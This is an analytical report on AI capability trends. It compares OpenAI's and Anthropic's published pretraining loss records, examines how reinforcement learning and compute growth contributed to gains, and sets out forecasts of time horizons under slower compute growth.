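The clearest evidence that ability could rise without better pretraining comes from comparing GPT-4o with o3. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this comparison in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) to respond to OpenAI's proposal that companies track progress by pretraining loss. He points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

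oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the losses and scores from Kaplan's post. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that the scores come from Anthropic's internal index, so the table adds Epoch AI's own for comparison.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
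| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index and 18 or 19 higher on Epoch AI's. The difference in their losses is about what OpenAI gained in one month at its rate before 2026, which Cotra and Denain put at 0.022 a year. Anthropic's own models followed a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

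GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable. The earlier estimates of when one method overtakes another assumed that the model with the lower loss is more capable. Since late 2024, that has been true only of models with similar post-training.

### Compute in another form

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg measured the value of reasoning in terms of pretraining compute. They used the usual relationship between pretraining compute and test scores to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On three tests of science and mathematics, reasoning raised early models' scores about as much as ten times the pretraining compute would have.

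The ECI scores lead to a similar estimate. GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and scored 11 points higher. At that rate, o1's 14-point lead over GPT-4o equals the gain from using about 17 times as much pretraining compute. The true figure should be higher, because some of GPT-4.5's gain must have come from improvements in methods over the two years between it and GPT-4.

Researchers usually count a tenfold reduction in training compute as algorithmic progress, without including the compute a model uses to answer. Ord cites two earlier estimates that raising answer-time compute 1,000-fold has the same effect as raising training compute 100-fold. By that rule, reasoning about 30 times as long should have the same effect as about ten times the training compute. This is what Ho and Berg found, so longer reasoning could account for nearly the whole gain. The match may be partly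 luck, since one of the estimates comes from board games.

As with the Transformer, the gain required both the method and the compute. An ordinary model benefits little from extra time. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment with running totals, letting a model answer repeatedly and taking the majority answer helped only slightly.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that much of the progress on advanced tests was possible only with more expensive models. But the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year because of competition, better chips and more efficient methods. A new ability may therefore need a lot of compute per answer when it first appears and far less two years later.

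So the share claim could still hold for 2023 to 2025 if "compute" includes training, running experiments and generating answers. Outsiders can't check this because the companies have published too little. OpenAI's original chart of o1's progress had no numbers on the compute axis, and Ord knew of no training curves from OpenAI for anything except contest mathematics. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on how the company allocates compute. Reports that separated pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and answers would make the claim much easier to check.

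### Why reinforcement learning was cheap at first

Ord concludes from the charts OpenAI did publish that reinforcement learning scales poorly. On one contest-mathematics test, using 100 times more compute per answer raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Both charts show roughly straight lines on a logarithmic axis, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 is consistent with this, since a 10,000-fold increase across o1 and o3 raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

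Ord suggests that one reason is that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. It may write thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether its final answer was right, whereas in pretraining every token in the text provides a correction. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

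Reinforcement learning could still improve models for little extra compute, because it started from almost nothing. The table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute changes the total compute for training, counting pretraining as 1. Ord estimates that each tenfold increase improves a model about as much as letting it write answers three times as long.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
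|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |

Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate o1 and o3. Based on a chart from xAI, Grok 4 appears to have reached the third row by July 2025, with as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, so Grok 4's timing is about what one would expect.

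After that, further gains from reinforcement learning require far more computing power. Ord estimates that it would take another millionfold increase in the computing power used for it to match the step from one GPT generation to the next. For xAI, that would mean building five new data centers for every chip in the data center that trained Grok 4, then running them on five years of the world's electricity.

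The estimate relies on one company's charts and mostly on one mathematics contest, and it assumes the methods stay the same as in 2025. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before the easy gains ran out. A year later, in November 2026, Epoch AI still put the ECI trend at 14 points a year. This doesn't refute him, because pretraining loss at OpenAI had begun to fall quickly in the meantime.

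Reinforcement learning also reversed the timing Sutton described, in which gains from compute look small in one year and large over several. When developers start using compute in a new way, they can increase it by a factor of thousands within a year or two at little cost, so the gains are large within a single research cycle. Later increases cost more and arrive more slowly. Sutton's claim about timing fits pretraining, where companies were already spending heavily, better than it fits a new stage of training.

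### A single step or a lasting change

The blogger nostalgebraist (November 2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that each leading company's progress sped up once, at a different date, and stayed faster. OpenAI's progress on ECI became about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it doubled. Both companies' progress was roughly steady before and after the change. A one-time improvement would instead have raised scores once and then left them growing at the old rate.

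nostalgebraist suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic both sped up because of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Many people, including METR's investigators, credit Anthropic's speedup largely to the help its researchers get from AI. But nobody explained OpenAI's similar speedup that way, because the coding agents of 2024 were not good enough. The frontier is also not moving at four times its original pace, as it should be if coding agents had caused a separate speedup on top of the one from reinforcement learning.

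Epoch AI's scores partly support this. OpenAI's models gained between 4 and 5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then 15 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. But Anthropic's best model was already improving quickly, by about 12 points a year, from Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024), and it continued at about the same rate until Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025). The older models' scores are also very uncertain.

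A harder problem for nostalgebraist is that Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before Anthropic's progress sped up. The argument therefore depends on how much reinforcement learning the company did and when, which it has not disclosed. Coding agents also became useful at about the time of the later break, so the dates alone can't rule them out as a cause.

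OpenAI's scores jumped when the company moved to reasoning, then kept rising faster than those of models that don't reason. They rose 14 points in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1. Over the following year, from o1 to GPT-5.2, they rose another 10 points, although pretraining had still barely improved. Models that don't reason gained 6 points a year.

Open models provide a test that excludes the first jump. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured each base model's pretraining loss on text and code newer than its training data. A formula using only that loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' ECI scores. At equal loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year (range 4.8 to 9.0), while the open frontier rose 13.3. The 52% mentioned earlier comes from the 6.9-point figure.

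Since all 19 models could already reason, the 6.9 points can't come from adding reasoning for the first time. Post-training and longer answers kept improving them for 18 months, at least as fast as models without reasoning had improved from all causes. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. OpenAI's gain of 10 points in the year after o1 is slightly above his range, which suggests that post-training mattered at least as much at OpenAI. For the open models, nearly half of the progress still came with lower pretraining loss, so OpenAI's long pretraining standstill was not typical of the field.

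## What the published records of pretraining loss show

Pretraining loss figures, which AI companies normally keep secret, show that OpenAI's pretraining standstill ended in early 2026. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, hoping that competing companies would agree on safety limits based partly on loss. Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models since Claude 1.

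### OpenAI's record

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. It reports the results as log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss.

The table combines the rounded figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the more exact ones that 机器之心 reported. The last column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave the correct token, calculated as a geometric mean.

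| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

At the end of 2025, GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was still close to GPT-4's. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. The first part of the drop in loss therefore only brought OpenAI back to the level of its largest model from the year before, and most of the drop came with later models.

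The long flat stretch contains fewer independent data points than models. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, and o3's is within 0.002 of theirs, so OpenAI probably built all three on one base model or on slight revisions of it, and their three points on the chart may represent a single large pretraining run.

Although typical probability rose by only seven points, Pachocki connects particular losses with new abilities. He says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Earlier research makes such thresholds plausible. Du (2024) found that pretraining loss predicted results on 12 sets of tasks regardless of model size, and that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value. But researchers can locate a threshold only after a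 model has crossed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss on OpenAI's chart.

### What loss on one company's code leaves out

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on its own private code because a high score on a public test could reflect memorization. Public test questions, or close copies of them, often appear in the training data of models trained on much of the web.

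However, OpenAI's test covers only one kind of text, code. A model's loss on one kind of text may not carry over to others, so Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) built a test from 585 sources, ranging from the New York Times to a Reddit forum on depression. Raschka mentions in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that developers still have to work out how much code to include in the training text. A developer who included more would probably get a lower loss on OpenAI's test, even if the model became no better at history or medicine.

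Pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning or from the reasoning a model writes before answering, so it missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025.

### METR's two lines

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures. On the first line, loss falls by 0.022 a year. On the second, which begins in February 2026, it falls by 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. By November the second line has fallen by about 0.117, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

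The ratio of 7.1 is uncertain because there are few models after the break. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. The fit leaves out the unreleased model, whose loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Including it would make the second line steeper, but the comparison would be unfair because OpenAI's chart plots released models at their release dates, often months after training, and the unreleased one at its test date.

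METR found no matching acceleration in models' abilities, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On Anthropic's version of the index, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the 0.141 fall in loss between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, only 27 points above o3, and some of that gain must have come from a year and a half of further reinforcement learning.

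A given fall in loss seems to have brought less general ability in 2026 than in early 2025. This would make sense if OpenAI's newer models improved more at predicting code than at other things. The comparison is rough, because a point on an ability index may not represent the same gain at every level.

### Why steady scaling should slow down

A scaling law predicts the opposite of what METR found. If compute grows by a factor g each year and the scaling exponent is a, the yearly rate at which loss falls is

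a × ln(g) × (reducible loss remaining).

When compute grows at a steady rate, the exponent a and the log of the yearly growth factor, ln(g), stay the same while the reducible loss shrinks, so the loss must fall more slowly over time. With an exponent of 0.1 and fivefold yearly growth, the loss curve should be about 62% as steep after three years as at the start, rather than seven times steeper.

For compute alone to make the line 7.1 times steeper, ln(g) would have to be 7.1 times larger. A company whose compute had been growing fivefold a year would need it to grow about 90,000-fold a year instead. Steady scaling with unchanged methods therefore can't explain OpenAI's record. The growth rate of compute, the methods and data, or the measurement must have changed.

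### Five explanations

Each possible cause leads to a different expectation for the next few models, and each needs figures that OpenAI has not published.

| Explanation | What should happen next | Figures that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed jump in compute | The fall slows once new data centers are in full use | Training compute of each model |
| Saved-up research | The fall slows after a few models | Dates when each method was ready |
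| Better data or methods | The fall lasts as long as new improvements do | Loss at equal compute, on several kinds of text |
| AI-assisted research | The fall continues or steepens, at several companies | Pace of research with and without AI |
| Measurement artefact | The break shrinks or vanishes on another test | Loss per character on a larger sample |

These explanations can overlap. OpenAI may have saved up better methods and then used them in much larger runs, with AI helping to fix problems.

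### Was it a delayed jump in compute?

The timing fits a prediction made before the losses were public. A commenter in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected gigawatt data-center sites, including OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, to be ready for individual AI companies in 2026, and thought the extra compute would then become visible in newly trained models. OpenAI also had room for a sudden increase in model size because it had gone a long time without making its main models much larger.

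The size of the fall is harder to explain. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and its loss was 0.034 lower. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.115 lower than GPT-4.5's. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by another 0.034, a drop of 0.115 would take about 3.4 tenfold increases, or 2,400 times GPT-4.5's compute. Fivefold yearly growth over the 21 months between the two models gives only about 17 times as much. With diminishing returns, the required increase would be even larger. If the scaling exponent is 0.1, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 implies an irreducible loss, the level that more compute can't get below, of about 0.745. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model is already lower than that.

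This calculation relies on one pair of models and on GPT-4's rounded loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which may have hidden part of GPT-4.5's gain. If the true gain was twice as large, matching GPT-6.2 Astra would take about 50 times GPT-4.5's compute instead of 2,400 times, which is still three times the trend. A jump in compute probably caused some of the fall, but not all of it.

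Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would come close to settling this question. If the newest models lay on the same curve as the old ones, the explanation would be compute. If they lay well below it, the explanation would be methods or data.

### Was it research released together?

gw considers the break unsurprising. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That date is close to METR's break. In gw's account, OpenAI first solved the problems that had held up its pretraining, then applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used the spare compute it had built up in several increasingly large runs. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, and gw puts five to six months between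 Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves time for another run.

gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its report, but does not claim to know that it is true. The account depends partly on Brockman's description, and he had an obvious interest in presenting a new model as a culmination of years of work. It does explain why the break was so sharp. A steady stream of small improvements would normally lower the loss a little with each new base model. If a company keeps reusing an old one, the improvements accumulate unseen until the next large run includes them all.

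The delay could also make scale-dependent methods more valuable, because they would gain most from OpenAI's first much larger run in two years. The published losses can't show how much of that gain would come from the methods and how much from the size of the run.

### Was it better data and methods?

Large gains in efficiency do occur. Magic's recipe matched a leading Chinese base model with about 50 times fewer operations. If OpenAI had found a 50-fold saving since GPT-4.5 and had also increased its compute 17-fold, its effective compute would have grown about 850-fold. On a log scale, that is almost nine tenths of the 2,400-fold increase calculated above. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it found such a saving, but trend growth in compute and one very good new recipe could together account for most of the fall in loss.

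The strongest testimony for the importance of better methods comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports Sam McCandlish's view that many recent gains came from better algorithms and that compute is a poorer guide to the frontier than outsiders expect. Kaplan goes further, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in ability. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Both statements can be true if compute now contributes more by helping researchers discover methods than by making any single training run larger.

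McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, Anthropic's experience may be a poor guide to OpenAI's.

Better data is hard to distinguish from better training methods on a single test. Measuring loss on many kinds of text, like the 585 sources that Bhagia and colleagues used, would make this easier. A better network design or optimizer should lower the loss on almost every kind, while a larger share of good code in the training text should lower it mostly on code. The unexpectedly small gain in ECI is slight evidence for the code explanation, but weaker reinforcement learning in the newest models could produce the same result.

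### Was it AI-assisted research?

Help from AI agents better explains why the fall would continue than why it began. A model released in February or March 2026 needed a recipe ready before its training run, probably by late 2025. If AI agents produced the break, they must have been making major contributions to pretraining research by then. They could have contributed more to later models. McCandlish expects that as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow.

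The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, and the public can see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. People with access to the internal data could not agree on a clear answer, so readers can't get one from a chart of 13 losses.

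Results from more models would help to show whether the fall in loss came from AI help or from a backlog of research, because a company can release a backlog only once, while the effect of AI help should persist. Loss was still falling in November with OpenAI's unreleased model, which slightly favors a lasting cause. But gw's account also allows for several larger runs in a row, so loss could keep falling for some months before the backlog ran out.

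### Could the break be an artefact?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the chart comes from the way OpenAI measured loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, who relays the concern on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that the code sample is small.

Even with a small sample, the differences between models' losses are more reliable than the losses themselves, because every model is tested on the same code. An unusually hard sample would raise the loss of every model. The greater risk is that some newer models trained on code that closely resembles the sample, which could happen even without a leak. If AI models wrote part of OpenAI's code, for example, later models may predict it better because they trained on similar AI-written text.

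The change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens is a more definite problem. O’Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that equally good models can have very different losses if they use different token vocabularies. Suppose a new vocabulary represents the same code with 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict, so a loss of 0.90 per token rises to 0.95, even though the model predicts the code as a whole as well as before.

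OpenAI roughly doubled its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If Pachocki's figures don't correct for this, they understate the progress made in 2024, one of the slow years. But the change came almost two years before the steep fall began, so it can't have caused it. For a new vocabulary alone to lower the loss from 0.876 to 0.761 in 2026, it would have had to split the same code into 15% more tokens. Developers generally prefer fewer tokens, because they make a model cheaper to run.

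Kaplan lists other factors that can change the loss without changing the finished model's ability, such as how a developer reduces the size of the training steps toward the end of pretraining, or a mismatch between the format of the test and the training text. Any of these could move a single point on the chart, but they are unlikely to explain a fall across several models in a row. The acceleration is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

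### Anthropic's record

Anthropic's losses cover almost the same years. 机器之心 read these values from Kaplan's chart:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
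| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 therefore doesn't mean that it predicted text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a loss of 0.761. Units alone can make a large difference. If a token has four characters, a model with a loss of 1.2 per token has a loss of 0.3 per character.

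Loss fell only modestly faster across Anthropic's released models in 2026, although 机器之心 describes the company's curve as dropping sharply that year. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by another 0.013. 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, which makes the later rate 0.031 a year, about one and a half times the earlier one. Anthropic announced the model in November, which would make the later rate 0.022 a year. With either date, the acceleration is much smaller than OpenAI's, which was sevenfold.

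Judging by the unreleased models, loss has recently been falling faster. Their loss fell by 0.013 from August to November, equivalent to 0.052 a year, or about two and a half times the rate before Mythos Preview. Three models over three months are too few to establish a trend. Joining them to the released models in one line would also be misleading, because Anthropic's unreleased model from August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out at least a month later.

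The chart also mixes models of different sizes. Sonnet is Anthropic's middle line, Opus is larger, and Fable is larger than Opus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower loss than Claude 3 Opus, which was released four months earlier. This suggests that better methods or data made up for its smaller size. The later fall from Sonnet's 0.279 to Mythos Preview's 0.250 may be due more to size.

McCandlish's statement that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations doesn't rule this out. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes such a low number more surprising. But Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more. These models have the lowest losses, so the disclosure is least informative about the part of the curve where compute matters most.

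The contrast between the companies is some evidence for gw's account. Anthropic kept lowering its loss between 2023 and early 2026, apart from the eight months when its three Sonnet models stayed level, so it had less of a backlog to release. OpenAI's loss stayed level for longer and then fell much faster. If AI-assisted research were the main cause of OpenAI's break, Anthropic would probably show a similar one, since its researchers also rely heavily on AI. But the companies' losses were measured on different test data, which could hide such a break, especially if OpenAI's code is unusually sensitive to recent improvements.

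### Quiet years and the timing claim

OpenAI's chart shows several years of small gains followed by a large one, but it doesn't illustrate the timing claim, which is about what happens when compute keeps growing. OpenAI's main models used little more pretraining compute in those years, so we would expect small gains whether returns to scale arrive early or late. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, equal to more than a year of progress at METR's earlier rate. That gain was there as soon as the larger run finished.

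If new data centers caused most of the 2026 fall, the delay was in obtaining the compute. A company may wait years for buildings, chips and electricity, but once it has them, the gains can appear within a single research cycle. This fits Sutton's broader account, in which researchers also had to wait for more computation. It conflicts with the narrower claim that a year of scaling yields little, because that one year would have yielded more than the previous three together. If better methods caused most of the fall, the fall is consistent with that claim, which allows new ideas to bring large gains within a cycle.

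Anthropic's record fits the timing claim better, though its shape attracted less attention. A fall in loss of 0.02 in a year is easy to overlook, but a fall of 0.063 over three years took the company from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. However, steady scaling alone should have made the yearly fall about a quarter smaller in 2026 than in the earlier period, and among released models it did not shrink. Faster growth in compute could explain this, but so could better methods, the explanation Kaplan and McCandlish give.

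## What to expect if compute growth slows

Most forecasts of AI progress assume that training compute will keep growing. If much of that progress comes from compute, and compute's gains look small in one year but large over several, then slower compute growth should slow progress, but the effect would be hard to notice at first. Suppose training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as the world's supply of AI chips does, instead of fivefold. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, reducible loss would fall by 9% in the first year instead of 15%, a difference that one good new method could hide. Over five years, it would fall by 37% instead of 55%.

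### Forecasts based on compute

Early forecasters compared the power of computers with that of the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train, rather than run, a system like the human brain. Cotra then forecast the growth of effective compute to estimate when a developer could afford that much, with a median date of 2050.

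That date depended on three growth rates, all of which now look too low. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, and the cost of frontier training has doubled about every seven months since 2020. Even a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, well below Epoch AI's best guess, halves the compute required in under eight months.

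Under Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes ten months. Cotra's 2050 forecast also depended on how much compute the system it predicted would need, which nobody knows, so we can't tell from the low growth rates alone how far off the forecast is.

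Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 and Epoch AI's later GATE model estimated the required compute in the same way. They also accounted for the possibility that AI could speed up its own development, by dividing software and hardware research into many tasks that AI could gradually take over. More recent forecasts still use effective compute as their measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that predicts when AI will become so useful for coding that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute that would take.

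### What could slow the growth

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations, at least 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, would probably be feasible by 2030. It found that electricity and chip production were the tightest limits. In November 2026, Epoch AI still thought the main trends were set to continue through 2030. But in 2025 two of its researchers, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, argued that growth in compute will slow because lead times are getting longer.

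Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build. The computing power of the largest site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. To maintain that pace, a company has to commit to 12 times today's capacity before it knows how well the next two years of models will sell.

Known plans suggest that computing capacity at single sites will grow more slowly. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, so the capacity of the largest site would grow 2.2-fold a year. But another company could finish a larger site first, and developers can spread one training run over several sites.

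Electricity becomes a harder limit as sites grow. The largest data centers now draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million US homes. If computing power at one of these sites kept growing 3.3-fold a year while the energy per operation halved every two years, the site would need about 13 gigawatts after three years.

Funding may also run short. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, and if it kept tripling every year, it would pass $1 trillion in 2029. No company could spend that much without a huge increase in revenue or in what investors are willing to lend.

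Compute growth may slow even without a shortage. Once training runs reach their longest sensible length, perhaps in 2027, growth falls from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year. If developers also stop taking a larger share of the world's chips each year, it falls to 2.5-fold, the rate at which the chip supply grows.

### A model of the slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. They assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that efficiency improves through experiments, which also take compute. Ideas may get harder to find, but steady growth in experiments can make up for that.

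When experimental compute has grown at a steady rate for long enough, efficiency grows at a fixed multiple of that rate. Call the multiple r. If experimental compute and training compute grow together, then

growth in time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth in compute,

where e is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth rates are logarithmic, so halving a fivefold yearly growth rate gives 2.2-fold growth, not 2.5-fold. The 1 in the formula represents larger training runs and the r represents better methods. Since compute drives both, halving its growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

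Earlier estimates attributed about half of AI progress to compute and the rest to better methods. Here, progress in methods slows along with compute growth, which in effect attributes all of the progress to compute.

To test whether e is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about a 10,000-fold range of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after the researchers adjusted for larger models trained on too little text for their size. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive. They also inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other tests.

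Suppose the time horizon is now one working week of 40 hours, and doubles every seven months while compute grows fivefold a year. After two years, compute growth falls to 2.5-fold a year. That is 57% of the old rate on a log scale, so in this model the horizon would then take 12.3 months to double.

| Time horizon | Reached if compute keeps growing fivefold | Reached if growth slows after two years |
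|---|---:|---:|
| One working month (167 hours) | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 3.3 years | 4.3 years |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 5.2 years | 7.7 years |

Nearby milestones arrive before the slowdown, so it doesn't delay them. The further away a milestone is, the more of the progress toward it happens at the slower rate.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. Under those projections, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would reach the same horizon seven years later than the simple trend suggests. If the flattening in their test is real and returns to compute diminish, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

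Including human researchers in the model makes little difference. When the team let algorithmic progress depend on staff as well as compute, and assumed that OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced time horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

Progress since then appears to have been faster than the model projected. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and with a doubling every seven months it would have reached 40 hours, a working week, in January 2028. Models were reportedly finishing week-long tasks by late 2026, more than a year before that. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. For compute alone to explain that increase, the logarithm of compute would have had to grow twice as fast as before.

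The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning makes up a sizable part of spending on compute and can no longer expand cheaply. If it does, the burst that the model failed to predict may have been temporary. But Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded the possibility that AI systems would do enough research to speed up progress without more compute.

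### Could AI researchers replace extra chips?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. They calculate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total, and argue that research as a whole should speed up enormously once the two are of similar size. But part of the growth in AI's work comes from having more chips to run it on, so a compute slowdown would weaken this argument too.

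Better software could still produce much of the progress. If models become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which can then look for further improvements. Whether this process speeds up or dies away depends on r, now defined more broadly as the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Effort includes researchers as well as experiments.

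If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last, even with a fixed number of chips. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, and a given research effort adds the same amount to efficiency each year, so each further percentage gain is harder. With r at 1.2, the second doubling takes 10.4 months, the third 9.1 and the tenth about 3.5. With r at 0.8, the second takes 13.8 months, the third 15.8 and the tenth about 42.

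For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use an estimated return to research effort of about 0.95, from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). This is so close to 1 that a small error would reverse the conclusion. But the estimate assumes that research labor and experimental compute grow together. Ho and Whitfill give labor about two thirds of the weight in research effort, so if only labor grows and compute is fixed, the return falls to about 0.64. They also warn that all existing estimates rely on flawed data and models.

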